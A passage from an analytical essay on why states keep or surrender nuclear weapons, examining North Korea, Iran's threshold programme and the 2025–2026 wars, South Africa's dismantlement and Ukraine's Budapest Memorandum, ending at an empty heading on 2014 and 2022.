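In 2018 Davenport and Atlas estimated that North Korea had 10 to 20 warheads. In August 2026 South Korea's defence minister cited estimates of 80 to 120, which no government had verified, according to Israel National News' *Kim Jong Un vows to expand nuclear capabilities, rejects denuclearization* (2026). The Cipher Brief's *The Strategic Failure on North Korea’s Nuclear Rise* reports that the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses in Seoul estimates between 127 and 150 and expects 400 by 2040. SIPRI estimates about 60. Nobody outside North Korea has counted the warheads, so researchers estimate how much plutonium and enriched uranium the country has made and how much goes into each weapon. Modest differences in their assumptions can double the total. Differences in method may explain some of the apparent growth since 2018, but hardly all of it.

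Trump said in August that he expected to see Kim by the end of the year. In November he flew to Asia for a summit with the Chinese and Russian presidents but left without meeting Kim (Euronews, *North Korea's leader highlights 'sovereignty' after rebuffing Trump offer for talks*, 2026). Within a week Kim had toured plants that make nuclear material and called for more weapons. He called the arsenal "an absolutely irreversible choice" as long as hostile powers use nuclear weapons to dominate others.

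Kim has left room for talks on other terms. In March he urged Washington to stop making disarmament a precondition for talks, according to Michigan Public's *Kim vows to 'irreversibly' cement North Korea's nuclear status* (2026). Yang Moo-jin, of the University of North Korean Studies in Seoul, told Reuters that Pyongyang would negotiate only as an equal nuclear power. Yang said it might discuss reducing its arsenal, but would expect to keep a minimum deterrent and have sanctions lifted. In early December Kim paid a state visit to China. The Chinese government would welcome a meeting between Kim and Trump, but only on China's terms, according to Hou's *Why China would welcome Trump-Kim talks, but only on its own terms* (2026).

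### Whether the lesson caused the policy

North Korea's nuclear weapons programme began long before Saddam fell in 2003, so his fall cannot be what made it want the weapons. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 under Soviet pressure and put off inspections for years. In 1992, inspectors found signs that it had secretly separated plutonium, one of the two materials that can fuel a bomb. It refused to let them see more and announced that it would leave the treaty, which led to the crisis of 1994. The Agreed Framework, signed that October, froze the plutonium work. By the late 1990s, North Korea was secretly buying centrifuge technology from A. Q. Khan, who also supplied Libya.

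North Korea also publicly claimed a right to nuclear weapons before the invasion of Iraq. In an October 2002 statement reprinted by Hayes and Bruce, the Foreign Ministry said the country was entitled to them and to "any type of weapon more powerful than that". The ministry cited Bush's inclusion of North Korea in an "axis of evil" and said he had made it a target for a preemptive nuclear strike. North Korea left the NPT on 10 January 2003, ten weeks before the war. Most governments expected an invasion of Iraq by then, so the prospect of one could have influenced that decision, but it cannot explain the plutonium of the early 1990s or the deals with Khan.

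North Korea tested nuclear devices in 2006 and 2009, before the 2011 war in Libya. The war could therefore at most have affected whether North Korea kept its weapons.

CSIS's *Preemptive Strikes, Deterrence, and Denuclearization* also argues that the programme developed too slowly for a government that thought it was in mortal danger, which would be a reason to doubt that fear drove it. The slow pace is weak evidence, because North Korea may have been working as fast as it could. Miller and Narang (2018), in *North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds*, point out that most theories of how states acquire nuclear weapons gave it little chance of succeeding at all, because it was poor, its ruler governed through personal loyalty, and it faced the threat of attack.

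The lesson therefore did not start the programme, but it may have become a sincere reason for refusing to end it. Supporters of that view cite the consistency of North Korea's statements over 23 years, but a government that merely found the argument useful would repeat it just as consistently. Most of the statements also came when Pyongyang needed an argument, such as after a nuclear test or a foreign demand for disarmament.

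Officials' private remarks are better evidence than their public statements. In 2011, North Korean officials made the point about Libya in a private meeting with Robert King, the American envoy on human rights in North Korea, which shows that they didn't use it only in the press. But King represented the government they were bargaining with, and diplomats use a good argument in private as readily as in public. Outsiders have no record of North Korea's leaders talking among themselves that compares to the tapes of Saddam complaining to his own advisers.

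Saif al-Islam Gaddafi said during the 2011 war that North Korea and Iran had both strongly advised Libya not to disarm, according to Abrams's column. If so, North Korea believed something like the lesson before what happened to Libya could illustrate it. But the only evidence is Saif's own statement, which he made while NATO was bombing his father's army. North Korea had also sold Libya missiles, so it had a commercial reason to advise against disarming.

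American officials have tended to take the North Koreans at their word. In 2017 Dan Coats, Trump's director of national intelligence, said the lesson of Libya was "If you had nukes, never give them up." Coats could read secret intelligence on North Korea, which makes his opinion worth more than most, but he was still inferring what Kim thinks, and he presented his view as what anyone would conclude from the public facts.

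### What North Korea did

North Korea's conduct often contradicted its statements. On 12 April 2003, six days after North Korea said that no treaty could protect it and three days after Baghdad fell, its Foreign Ministry dropped its demand for one-on-one talks with the United States. The ministry said it would "not stick to any particular dialogue format" if Washington changed its policy. The Bush administration had insisted on including other countries in the talks. The Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 14 April, 2003* (2003) records that Ra Jong-yil, South Korea's national security adviser, thought the war in Iraq had played a part in the change. Other officials gave more credit to pressure from China and Russia.

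If Ra was right, the invasion of Iraq pushed North Korea towards negotiation in the same week that its diplomats cited the war as a reason not to trust any agreement. Some American officials concluded that Bush's toughness was working. Both North Korean reactions make sense for a frightened government, which would want a stronger deterrent in the long run and fewer quarrels with Washington in the meantime.

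The talks eventually included six governments. In a joint statement of September 2005, North Korea committed to abandoning all its nuclear weapons and existing nuclear programmes and returning to the NPT. The United States affirmed that it did not intend to attack or invade North Korea with nuclear or conventional weapons. The North Korean Foreign Ministry had called such written promises useless in 2003. Within two days of the statement, the ministry was demanding a civilian reactor, and by early 2006 it was complaining about American financial sanctions. North Korea tested its first bomb that October. It still continued to trade away parts of the programme, shutting down the Yongbyon complex in 2007 and blowing up a cooling tower there in 2008, but it suspended work on disabling the complex that August.

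The agreement of 29 February 2012 is harder to reconcile with the lesson. North Korea's Foreign Ministry had publicly called Gaddafi's bargain with the Americans a trick, yet four months after his death North Korea made its own bargain with them. It agreed to stop nuclear tests, long-range missile tests and uranium enrichment at Yongbyon, and to let inspectors return, while the United States offered 240,000 tonnes of food. The deal collapsed within weeks because North Korea announced a satellite launch, which Washington regarded as a missile test, and carried it out in April.

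In these deals, North Korea agreed to freeze work, shut plants and demolish structures that it could rebuild or do without, but it never handed over a weapon. It promised to do so in 2005 but set no date. That record contradicts the sweeping statements about inspections and treaties, but it fits a narrower rule that a state should never give up anything it could not get back if the other side broke its word. Libya broke that rule in January 2004, when it let American aircraft take its centrifuges to Tennessee.

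The same record also fits a government that wanted food, fuel and time, and drew no lesson from Libya. North Korea had already followed the rule before either war, under the Agreed Framework, when it froze its reactor and kept the plutonium it already had. Its behaviour before the two wars looks so similar to its behaviour afterwards that neither war can explain much of it.

### Learning from other people's disasters

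Political scientists have studied how leaders learn from history in governments that leave better records than North Korea's. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis argued that leaders learn most from events they experienced firsthand, events early in their adult lives, or events with great consequences for their country. He also argued that they pay more attention to what happened than to why. A leader who reasons this way will remember that Gaddafi gave up his weapons programmes and was later killed, but will not ask whether his centrifuges could ever have produced a bomb.

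On Jervis's account, Libya should matter more to Kim Jong Un than it did to his father. Kim Jong Il had grown up with the Korean War and American nuclear threats, and had been running the country for years when Saddam fell. His son was still in his twenties when he took over in December 2011, about two months after rebels killed Gaddafi. But within five months he had agreed to the food deal with Washington and then wrecked it, so if Libya had made a deep impression on him, it had not yet stopped him from bargaining.

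*Analogies at War* (1992), Yuen Foong Khong's study of how the United States went to war in Vietnam, examines whether leaders use history only to sell decisions they have already made. Khong found that in the internal debates of 1965, American officials used the same comparisons as they did in public, above all with the Korean War. He also found that the Korean comparison helped to explain which option they chose. They rejected the heaviest bombing partly because they remembered that China had entered the Korean War when American forces came too close to its border.

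North Korea's private debates cannot be observed, but Khong's second check can be applied to its policy. Gaddafi's fate gives Kim a reason to keep some nuclear weapons, but no obvious reason to want hundreds of them or to call, as he did in November 2026, for small battlefield weapons for use "across multiple domains for different missions". A few dozen warheads that could survive an attack and reach Seoul, Tokyo or an American city should be enough to prevent an invasion. The lesson therefore explains the refusal to disarm much better than it explains the size and variety of the arsenal. Kim may be planning to fight with these weapons or to bully South Korea with them. He may also fear that a first strike like the one on Iran could destroy a small arsenal, a lesson he would have drawn from 2026 rather than from Libya.

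North Korea's leaders most likely wanted the bomb for reasons that predated the Iraq and Libya cases, then saw both cases as confirmation and found that they made strong arguments for keeping it. They probably believe what they say about Gaddafi, but it is much less likely that they would have given up their weapons if he were still alive. North Korea's position hardened between 2018 and 2026 as its arsenal grew, its relations with China and Russia warmed, and Kim saw the talks with Trump fail. The Libyan case does not explain this change, because the evidence from it had been complete since 2011.

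### Seoul's refusal to risk a war

Park and Kidron's explanation is that South Korea, unlike Israel, would not risk a war to stop a neighbour from building a bomb. It leaves out North Korea's beliefs.

Kim Young-sam, the first of three South Korean presidents who governed before the North had tested a bomb, pleaded with Clinton in 1994 not to bomb Yongbyon. His successor, Kim Dae-jung, saw preventing war as his life's mission and hoped to win over the North through trade and dialogue. Roh Moo-hyun, who took office in 2003, wrote in his memoir that he had talked the Americans out of surgical strikes. He promised South Koreans that there would be no military action against the North while he was president, because he thought North Korea would trust him only if he ruled it out.

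Israeli leaders accepted greater and greater risks over the same decades. In 1981 Menachem Begin worried mainly about his pilots and the new peace with Egypt. In 2007 Israel kept silent about its attack on the Syrian reactor so that Syria would not feel obliged to retaliate. Before the campaign of 2025 Israeli planners expected heavy civilian casualties at home, and the government attacked anyway. Park and Kidron think the Hamas attack of October 2023 had persuaded Israelis that waiting for a threat to grow was worse than accepting the losses involved in removing it. They add that such a policy needs public support, an ally that keeps supplying weapons, and good intelligence.

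The obvious objection is that Seoul's leaders may have been no more timid than Israel's but had much more to lose because of geography. A strip of land four kilometres wide separates the two Koreas, and nearly all of South Korea is within range of the North's artillery or short-range missiles. Iraq and Iran are hundreds of kilometres from Israel. Park and Kidron acknowledge this difference, as well as the memory of the Korean War and the hope of reunification, but they say that none of these determined the South Korean presidents' choice. Their evidence is Kim Young-sam's later regret, which is weaker evidence than they suggest because by the time he expressed it he knew that North Korea had tested a bomb and that the war he feared had not happened.

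CSIS notes that American presidents considered attacking North Korea in 1994, 2002 and 2017, but decided against it each time because they feared that the fighting would spread and were not sure that bombing would end the programme. According to an article on the defence website 19FortyFive, 1994 was the most feasible moment, since North Korea had no tested weapon and the United States was not fighting elsewhere. By 2003 the war in Iraq was tying down American forces, so the invasion that North Korea's diplomats held up as a warning probably made their own country safer for a few years.

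Park and Kidron's argument is about how North Korea managed to get the bomb, so it can be true even if the lesson explains why Kim keeps it. But it weakens one of the main pieces of evidence for the lesson, the contrast between Gaddafi's fall and the Kims' survival. North Korea survived for 53 years between the Korean armistice and its first nuclear test, including the crisis of 1994, when it may have had enough plutonium for a bomb or two. The damage it could do to Seoul with ordinary artillery, and South Korean presidents' unwillingness to risk that damage, largely protected it then.

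Kim told his parliament in March 2026 that nuclear weapons had deterred war. They very likely do so now, since North Korea could respond to an attack by destroying a city in the United States or an allied country. But they cannot have done so while North Korea was still building them, and that period matters most to a government deciding whether to start or continue a programme. A ruler who follows North Korea's advice but has no other way to threaten a city, as North Korea could threaten Seoul, risks being attacked before the bomb is ready.

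## Iran, 2003 to 2026: a state that neither disarmed nor built a weapon

Iran risked attack for more than twenty years by keeping the means to make a bomb without making one. Israel and the United States attacked it in June 2025 and again in February 2026.

Iran suspended its weapons project, known as AMAD, in 2003 but kept developing uranium enrichment, which it said was for civilian power. The 2015 nuclear agreement limited that work in exchange for sanctions relief. Iran was keeping to the limits when Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, and it began to exceed them in 2019. In 2023 American intelligence still saw no move to build a bomb, according to The Iran Primer, a website of the United States Institute of Peace. By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to an IAEA estimate cited in RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists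 Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). With further enrichment, that would be enough for about ten bombs. On 12 June the agency found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Israel attacked the next day, and American aircraft joined in bombing the main nuclear sites.

### Khamenei on Gaddafi

Gaddafi was still urging Iran to follow his example and give up its nuclear programme in 2008, when he visited Tunisia. In a speech in Mashhad on 21 March 2011, two days after the bombing of Libya began, Ali Khamenei said that Gaddafi had handed over his nuclear facilities "like a child who is glad to be given a chocolate" (quoted in Homayounvash, 2011, *Operation Odyssey Dawn and a Nuclear Instruction Undone*).

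The official Arabic summary of the speech, Leader.ir's *القائد* (2011), suggests a somewhat different argument from the disarmament lesson it resembles. Khamenei was explaining why Arabs had risen against their rulers. He thought the rulers had wounded their peoples' dignity, and cited Hosni Mubarak's part in blockading Gaza and Gaddafi's surrender of his nuclear equipment in response to empty threats and Western promises. On this account, disarmament hurt Gaddafi by humiliating Libyans rather than by leaving him open to NATO's bombers. Khamenei added that Iran's officials had faced the same threats and responded by expanding the country's nuclear capabilities.

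Another version of his remarks that year, quoted in Manara Magazine's *Iran Is Drawing the Wrong Lesson from Libya's Experience* (2026), is closer to what North Korea was saying. In it, Khamenei says that Gaddafi loaded his equipment onto a ship and told the Westerners to take it, and "then they decided to attack Libya and take their oil".

Khamenei did not wish that Gaddafi had survived. In the Mashhad speech he condemned both Gaddafi's killing of civilians and the Western intervention "100 percent", and complained that the West could have given the rebels anti-aircraft weapons, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's Khamenei*. He later told a conference in Tehran that the Libyans would have won without NATO, "perhaps later", according to Radio Zamaneh's *Iranian leader condemns NATO interference in Libya*. If he was right, a nuclear bomb that kept NATO away would only have delayed Gaddafi's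 fall. He was probably wrong, since Gaddafi's army had reached the edge of Benghazi when the air strikes began. Even so, the Iranian leader whom people quote most often on Libya did not hold the lesson's third premise, at least in public.

Iran's leaders left a clearer record on Libya than on Iraq. Saddam had invaded their country in 1980 and fired missiles at its cities, so the American invasion of Iraq rid them of an enemy but put an American army on their border. Their conduct in 2003 suggests that they were alarmed. They suspended the weapons project and unofficially offered Washington a "grand bargain". In Homayounvash's account, Iran hinted in the offer that it might stop treating its nuclear programme as a matter of national security. The Bush administration turned the offer down. North Korea also became more willing to negotiate in April 2003, so both governments seem to have reacted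 to the invasion by looking for a deal.

Homayounvash expected the Libyan war to move Iran closer to a deterrent of its own, because Tehran would conclude that NATO would not have attacked a Libya that still had its programme. Four years later, Iran accepted the strictest limits its programme had ever had. The war did not stop Iran from bargaining, though Libya's example may have influenced which limits it would accept.

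### The infrastructure and the bomb

Khamenei's statements over the following decade were fairly consistent. In February 2012 he told nuclear scientists Iran would prove that nuclear weapons "do not bring about power", according to The Iran Primer's *Khamenei Denies Nuclear Weapon*. A year later he said Iran did not intend to build them but that the United States could not stop it if it did (The Iran Primer's *Khamenei*). In June 2023 he was open to a new agreement as long as the "infrastructure of our nuclear industry" stayed untouched, and warned officials that Iran had suffered before from trusting Western promises.

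So Khamenei drew a narrower lesson from Libya than Pyongyang did. He wanted to keep the equipment and knowledge that Gaddafi had given away, but said that Islam forbade the weapon itself. He also doubted that the weapon was his enemies' real concern. Crisis Group quotes him as calling the bomb "merely an excuse" for governments that wanted to "remove all elements of power from Iran". Someone who believes that has no reason to disarm, because another demand would follow, but also can't expect a bomb to end the dispute.

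Other Iranians thought a bomb would make the country less safe. Mohammad Javad Zarif, the foreign minister who negotiated the 2015 agreement, wrote in 2014 that even being suspected of wanting one harmed Iran, because its neighbours would respond in ways that took away its conventional military advantage. But Ali Larijani, an adviser to Khamenei, told state television in spring 2025 that Iran did not want a bomb but would have to build one if the United States attacked. After the June war, about seventy members of parliament asked the Supreme National Security Council to let Iran make nuclear weapons and keep them as a deterrent.

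Either camp could cite the war of June 2025 in its favour. Zarif's side could say that Iran was bombed because of suspicion about its nuclear programme, while the legislators could answer that Iran had stopped short of a weapon for more than twenty years and was bombed anyway.

An American diplomat who watched Libya's nuclear equipment leave Tripoli in January 2004, and was ambassador to neighbouring Tunisia in 2011, argues in Manara Magazine that Khamenei misread the whole episode. The diplomat blames Gaddafi's fall on repression, corruption and economic mismanagement, says that "all of the nuclear weapons in the world" would not have saved him, and advises Iran's leaders to govern better. This is a persuasive account of why Libyans rebelled, but a much less persuasive one of why the rebels won, since they were losing until foreign aircraft intervened, and a working bomb would probably have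 deterred that intervention. The advice does suit Iran, where the government killed thousands of protesters in January 2026. No foreign power had caused that revolt, and a warhead would have been useless against it, as it would have been against the crowds in Benghazi.

### The war that began on 28 February 2026

The United States and Iran had opened a new round of talks on 6 February. The attack three weeks later ended them, just as Israel's attack on 13 June 2025 had ended the round that began that April. Iran has therefore been attacked twice during negotiations, and both attacks came after the American withdrawal of 2018. Of the lesson's premises, Iran's case most strongly supports the fourth, that nobody can hold stronger states to their promises.

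American and Israeli officials gave several reasons for the war, and the reasons changed. They called it self-defence against Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. They cited the killing of the protesters and Iran's support for armed groups abroad, and Trump's administration also spoke of taking Iranian oil. Trump and Netanyahu called on Iranians to seize power once the bombing had crippled the state. Washington later narrowed its demands to Iran's nuclear programme and the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet of the Persian Gulf. Iran had closed the strait to most shipping in reply to the attack, causing the largest interruption of oil supplies on record.

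Mojtaba Khamenei became supreme leader on 8 March. Fortune (2026) reports that the strike that killed his father also wounded him. In a statement at the end of April, he counted nuclear and missile capabilities among the national assets that Iranians would protect "just as they protect the country's waters, land and airspace", according to PBS. American intelligence considers him more willing than his father to build nuclear weapons (Gulf News' *Iran's new leader Mojtaba Khamenei seen as more hawkish on nuclear arms*). How much control he has over such decisions is uncertain. By July he had still not appeared in public, and Abbas Araghchi, the foreign minister, said he had never met Khamenei and that a six-member security committee had run the nuclear talks (The Jerusalem Post's *Iran FM reveals security committee led nuclear talks*).

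The June memorandum, which lifted both Iran's blockade of the strait and an American blockade of Iranian ports, lasted three weeks. In August Trump halted talks and tightened the blockade and sanctions (Stephen N R, *What's next in Iran war?*). By early November Mojtaba Khamenei had authorised new talks, but they stalled over which side should concede first (Ynet, *Iran-US talks stall as Arab states warn Tehran against infrastructure attacks*, 2026). Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, then denied that any talks were taking place. He told a Lebanese broadcaster that Iran "will not remove a single atom of enriched nuclear material" and that it had informed Russia, the most likely destination for the uranium, of this decision.

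Large-scale fighting between the two countries has mostly stopped, and Trump said on 9 November that the war was "effectively over" militarily. But on 4 December Iran's top security official said Iran's seven conditions for reopening the strait were non-negotiable, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. By then the American navy had turned back at least 163 ships under the blockade and guided more than 4,000 commercial vessels out of the Gulf. Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes after forming a new government. Counts of the dead in Iran range from about 3,400 to 7,650.

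### Why Iran was attacked, and why its government is still there

One explanation for the attack on Iran is that it had no bomb. Al Majalla's *Iran and global lessons in nuclear deterrence* sums up the rule as "have them or lose the ability to make them", and observes that no country with nuclear weapons has faced an attack of this kind. Nuclear weapons do not prevent every attack, since Iran has fired missiles at Israel, which is widely believed to have them. But nobody has tried to destroy a nuclear-armed government by bombing it. DW's *North Korea watches and learns as US attacks Iran* (2026) quotes the research group 38 North, which put "nuclear weapons provide real protection" at the top of its list of what Pyongyang would learn from the war.

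If Iran had had a few deliverable warheads, it very likely would not have been attacked. Its lack of a bomb is therefore one reason the attack was possible, but it can't explain why anyone wanted to attack, because nearly every country lacks nuclear weapons and the United States bombs very few of them.

The attackers say Iran was getting too close to a nuclear weapon. That explanation fits Debs and Monteiro's model of preventive war, and it fits June 2025 well, when Israel struck the day after the IAEA's finding and the bombs fell on enrichment plants. The February 2026 attack is harder to explain this way. Trump had said the June strikes "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, but some months later, as CNN notes, he called Iran an "imminent" threat. The two statements can hardly both have been true. The preventive explanation could still be right, because inspectors could no longer monitor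 the bombed sites and could not say how much uranium had survived. In the model, a stronger state is more likely to attack when it knows less, so the June strikes may have made a second war more likely by reducing what inspectors could see.

Yet the choice of targets counts against the view that the war was mainly meant to stop an Iranian bomb. Netanyahu had lobbied Trump for a strike on Iran's leaders, and the war opened with the killing of a leader who had publicly forbidden the bomb for two decades. American intelligence judges that his successor is keener to have one. A government whose main aim was to keep Iran from a nuclear weapon might have hesitated to kill him. Iran also looked unusually weak that winter. Its currency had collapsed in December, and it had just put down the largest protests in years. The timing suits a war to overthrow a weak government at least as well as a war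 to stop a bomb, and Butt's view that Iraq was chosen as an enemy partly because it was convenient could easily be adapted to Iran.

Other observers put more weight on the fact that Iran's government survived a very large war without nuclear weapons. Kim Sang-woo, a former South Korean politician, told DW in March that the Americans had expected to finish quickly and now seemed to be stuck. Iran relied on missiles, drones and, above all, its power to close the Strait of Hormuz, which probably qualifies as a strategic capability. The June memorandum traded an end to one blockade for an end to the other, and did not require Iran to hand over its uranium first, as the Libya model would have.

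Iran's ability to close the strait was, however, a poor guarantee of survival. It did not save Ali Khamenei or deter Israel and the United States, which attacked anyway, either because they doubted that Iran would close the strait or because they thought the war would be over before a closure mattered. Nobody has yet sent an army to Tehran, whereas American troops took Baghdad and Libyan militias took Tripoli. Lord Richards doubted that air power would have brought down Gaddafi without fighters on the ground, and Iran's survival so far may show the limits of bombing more than the strength of its deterrent. It is also too early to know whether Iran's government will last. Saddam's government survived a large war without nuclear weapons in 1991, then fell twelve years later.

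These explanations could all be true. Suspicion about a bomb could have supplied a motive for the war, the absence of a bomb could have made the risk of attacking seem acceptable, and the strait could have made the war too damaging to finish. But they lead to very different advice for a threshold state. If the lack of a bomb was decisive, the state should finish one as fast as it can. If nearness to a bomb was decisive, racing to finish one is the most dangerous thing it could do, and it would be safer well back from the threshold, with inspectors present. If the strait saved the government, a threshold state should spend its money on missiles and sea mines.

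### What evidence would decide between them

The record of the February talks would help most in explaining why the United States attacked. If Iran offered to give up its enriched uranium and the United States attacked anyway, the nuclear programme was at most a secondary motive. The rejected Iraqi offers of 2002 and 2003 suggest the same about weapons programmes in the Iraq war. If Iran refused, or offered only a pause, the case that the United States attacked to prevent Iran from building a weapon is much stronger.

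American and Israeli planning papers would show why the attack came when it did. If a new estimate of how soon Iran could build a warhead set the date, that would suggest the aim was prevention. If the date depended on news of where Khamenei and his commanders would be meeting, that would suggest regime change. The papers might also show whether planners worried that Iran had already assembled a crude device. If they considered that possibility and dismissed it, Iran's lack of a bomb did remove an obstacle to attack. If they never considered it, they were perhaps less sensitive to nuclear danger than people who draw the lesson assume, and a small or doubtful arsenal might not have stopped them.

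Trump's reasons for accepting a ceasefire in April would help explain why the government survived. He may have been worried about oil prices, or he may have run out of targets worth hitting. If Israel resumes its strikes in the next few months, its choice of targets may also show whether the war is meant to prevent Iran from building a weapon. Strikes on the tunnels near Isfahan would suggest that it is, but that would be hard to argue if Israel targeted Mojtaba Khamenei and left the uranium where it is.

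On present evidence, preventing Iran from building a weapon was probably the main motive for the attack in June 2025. It was one of several motives in February 2026, when the hope of overthrowing a weakened government seems to have mattered at least as much. Iran's experience therefore weakens the case for keeping an unfinished programme. Its programme was far more advanced than Libya's, whose equipment was largely still in its boxes, according to Mohamed ElBaradei, as cited by Al Majalla. Yet the programme gave Iran's enemies a reason to attack and did not deter them. Only a finished weapon might have deterred them, and Iran would have had to build it while being watched by two intelligence services that knew its supreme leader's location.

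### Other governments since the war

Kim Jong Un said in March that events had vindicated North Korea's arsenal, but there is little sign so far of other governments openly drawing the same lesson from Iran. Most of the evidence consists of analysts' predictions. Al Majalla expects more countries with dangerous neighbours to seek nuclear weapons as insurance, but cautions that they may not succeed, and that a country which tries is more likely to end up insecure like Iran than secure like North Korea.

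The countries usually named as the next that might build a bomb had reasons to want one before the war. Mohammed bin Salman, the Saudi crown prince, told American television in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, his country would follow as soon as possible. In South Korea, polls had for several years found that roughly seven in ten people favoured a national bomb. Both countries are reacting to a neighbour's weapons programme, and neither has an arsenal to surrender, so they are poor evidence that anyone has learned from what happened to Gaddafi or Khamenei.

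The Gulf states have reacted mainly to Iran's missiles. Iran struck them because they host American bases, and Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Bahrain struck back. In November, Ynet reported, Arab governments warned Tehran that they might retaliate together if it attacked their infrastructure. Being targeted because of their alliance with the United States could in time lead one of them to want its own deterrent or more American air defences.

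Official statements may be a bad guide to what governments have concluded from Iran. Kim can boast about the lesson because he already has the weapons, but a government that had decided it needed them would have good reason to keep quiet until it had built them.

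## South Africa, Ukraine and Syria: other states that gave weapons up

South Africa kept its nuclear weapons secret even after it had destroyed them. On 24 March 1993 its president, F. W. de Klerk, told parliament that the country had built six and had since taken them all apart. It is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. People who draw lessons about disarmament from Iraq and Libya seldom mention South Africa.

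### Why South Africa built the bomb

*Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session* (1993) traced the nuclear programme to 1974, when the white minority government feared Soviet expansion in southern Africa. Cuban troops began to build up in Angola the next year, and South Africa was too isolated to count on outside help. It planned seven bombs, the fewest it thought would allow for testing and still leave a credible deterrent. NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* gives each an estimated yield of 10 to 18 kilotons, about the same as the Hiroshima bomb.

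If a war went badly, South Africa's government planned to tell the United States or another major power in confidence that it had nuclear weapons, hoping to alarm that power into intervening. It did not plan to drop them on anyone. Pauly quotes P. W. Botha, de Klerk's predecessor, as saying, "Once we set this thing off, the Yanks will come running."

In 1975 South Africa became the first country the United States sanctioned over a nuclear programme. Two years later Soviet satellites photographed a test site in the Kalahari Desert, and Washington threatened serious consequences if South Africa used it. South Africa promised that it had no intention of developing nuclear explosives, then built them in secret. Its officials expected foreign governments to go on punishing the country for apartheid, whatever it did about the bomb. André Buys, who later chaired a working group on nuclear strategy,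 remembered the reasoning as "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty."

Pauly treats South Africa as a clear case of the assurance dilemma. In the early 1980s Ronald Reagan tried to separate the disputes over apartheid and the bomb by easing pressure on the first, but he also eased it on the second. In 1986 Congress overrode his veto and put both demands into a single sanctions law. By then sanctions were hurting the economy, which grew by about 1.6 per cent a year between 1975 and 1991 while the population grew by 3 per cent. Even so, a cabinet committee that reviewed the nuclear programme in September 1985 decided to keep it.

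### Why de Klerk dismantled it

De Klerk took office in September 1989 and told a few ministers and officials that he meant to legalise the African National Congress (ANC), the main Black liberation movement, and to dismantle the bombs. He knew that neither step alone would end the sanctions. At a cabinet retreat that December he said the government could hold out for another ten or fifteen years, but would then have to negotiate from weakness.

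The original reason for the bombs was also disappearing. Cuba had agreed to withdraw 50,000 troops from Angola, and the Soviet bloc was breaking up. De Klerk told parliament that a deterrent had become superfluous and an obstacle to better foreign relations.

De Klerk did not mention the explanation that Babbage finds most plausible in *White Elephants*, that the government wanted to keep the bomb away from a future ANC government. Pauly also lists racist fears of leaving nuclear weapons to a Black-majority government among the motives, along with worries about who would control them during the political upheaval. De Klerk was unlikely to say so in 1993, when he was negotiating with the ANC. The government destroyed the hardware and designs as well as the bombs, which fits Babbage's explanation but also fits the government's plan to hide that the bombs had ever existed.

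Under the plan de Klerk approved in November 1989, South Africa would admit that it had enriched uranium to weapons grade but not that it had made weapons. Officials feared that a full confession would bring new punishment. Their fear grew in 1991, when they watched UN inspectors blow up Iraqi facilities and worried that the same people might come to South Africa. Waldo Stumpf, a senior official in the nuclear programme, recalled thinking that the public would see "another Iraq, another Saddam Hussein". South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991, and President Bush lifted the sanctions imposed by the 1986 law the same day. IAEA inspectors saw several hundred kilograms of weapons-grade uranium on the list South Africa gave them but did not ask what it had been for, so officials never had to lie, according to Stumpf.

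South Africa drew a lesson from Iraq twelve years before North Korea did, but the lesson was about disclosing its past weapons programme, and it came too late to affect the decision to disarm. De Klerk disclosed the programme in 1993 because rumours of hidden uranium had persisted. The CIA's *South Africa* (1993), a secret note written the next day, gave the same reason. The IAEA then checked the weapons sites too, but could not confirm until 2010 that no significant amount of material was missing, because inspectors had to open and measure every drum of nuclear waste.

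No foreign attack followed, mainly because no foreign power had a reason left to attack. The Cubans were going home, and de Klerk was ending apartheid, the policy that had turned most of the world against his government. But his party lost power to Nelson Mandela's ANC in the April 1994 election. South Africa is therefore good evidence that a state can give up finished bombs and be safe, but it is much less reassuring for Kim Jong Un, who wants to stay in office. Keeping the bombs could not have kept de Klerk's party in power, since they were useless against strikes, protests and foreign bankers who called in their loans.

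### Who controlled Ukraine's warheads

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, it left about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads in Ukraine and a larger number of short-range ones. Only Russia and the United States had more on their soil. Russia had removed the short-range weapons by May 1992, leaving only the long-range ones in dispute.

Ukraine held these warheads but could not fire them, because the launch codes were in Moscow and the command system ran through Russian officers. Soldiers who had sworn loyalty to Kyiv guarded many of the bases, and the Ukrainian government claimed to own the weapons inside. Ukraine could perhaps have blocked a launch from its territory.

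Ukraine used the nuclear weapons on its territory to bargain for compensation and a binding guarantee of its security. The United States helped to pay for dismantling the missiles, and Russia supplied fuel for Ukraine's power reactors in return for the uranium in the warheads. The Americans refused to give a guarantee because it might have obliged them to fight for Ukraine, and offered assurances instead. The last warhead left for Russia in June 1996.

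### What the Budapest Memorandum promises

The presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States and the British prime minister signed the *Memorandum on Security Assurances* (1994) in Budapest on 5 December 1994. It has six short points. Russia, Britain and the United States:

- reaffirm that they will respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders;
- reaffirm that they will not threaten or use force against it, except in self-defence or otherwise in line with the UN Charter;
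- will not use economic pressure to make Ukraine serve their interests;
- will seek immediate Security Council action to help Ukraine if it suffers aggression, or a threat of aggression, "in which nuclear weapons are used";
- will not use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, unless it attacks them or their allies alongside a nuclear-armed state;
- will consult one another and Ukraine if a question arises about these commitments.

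Most of the Budapest Memorandum repeats promises that the United States, Britain and Russia had already made elsewhere, so it often uses the verb "reaffirm". The three mainly promise not to harm Ukraine themselves. If one of them attacked Ukraine with conventional weapons, the others would only have to consult Ukraine. The promise to go to the Security Council is also weak against Russia, which has a veto there.

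The title of the Budapest Memorandum has caused some confusion because the English version refers to "assurances", while the Russian and Ukrainian versions use a word that normally means "guarantees". All three versions are equally valid, so Ukrainians who say their country received guarantees are quoting the title correctly, but the commitments in its six points are no stronger in Ukrainian than in English.

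### 2014 and 2022

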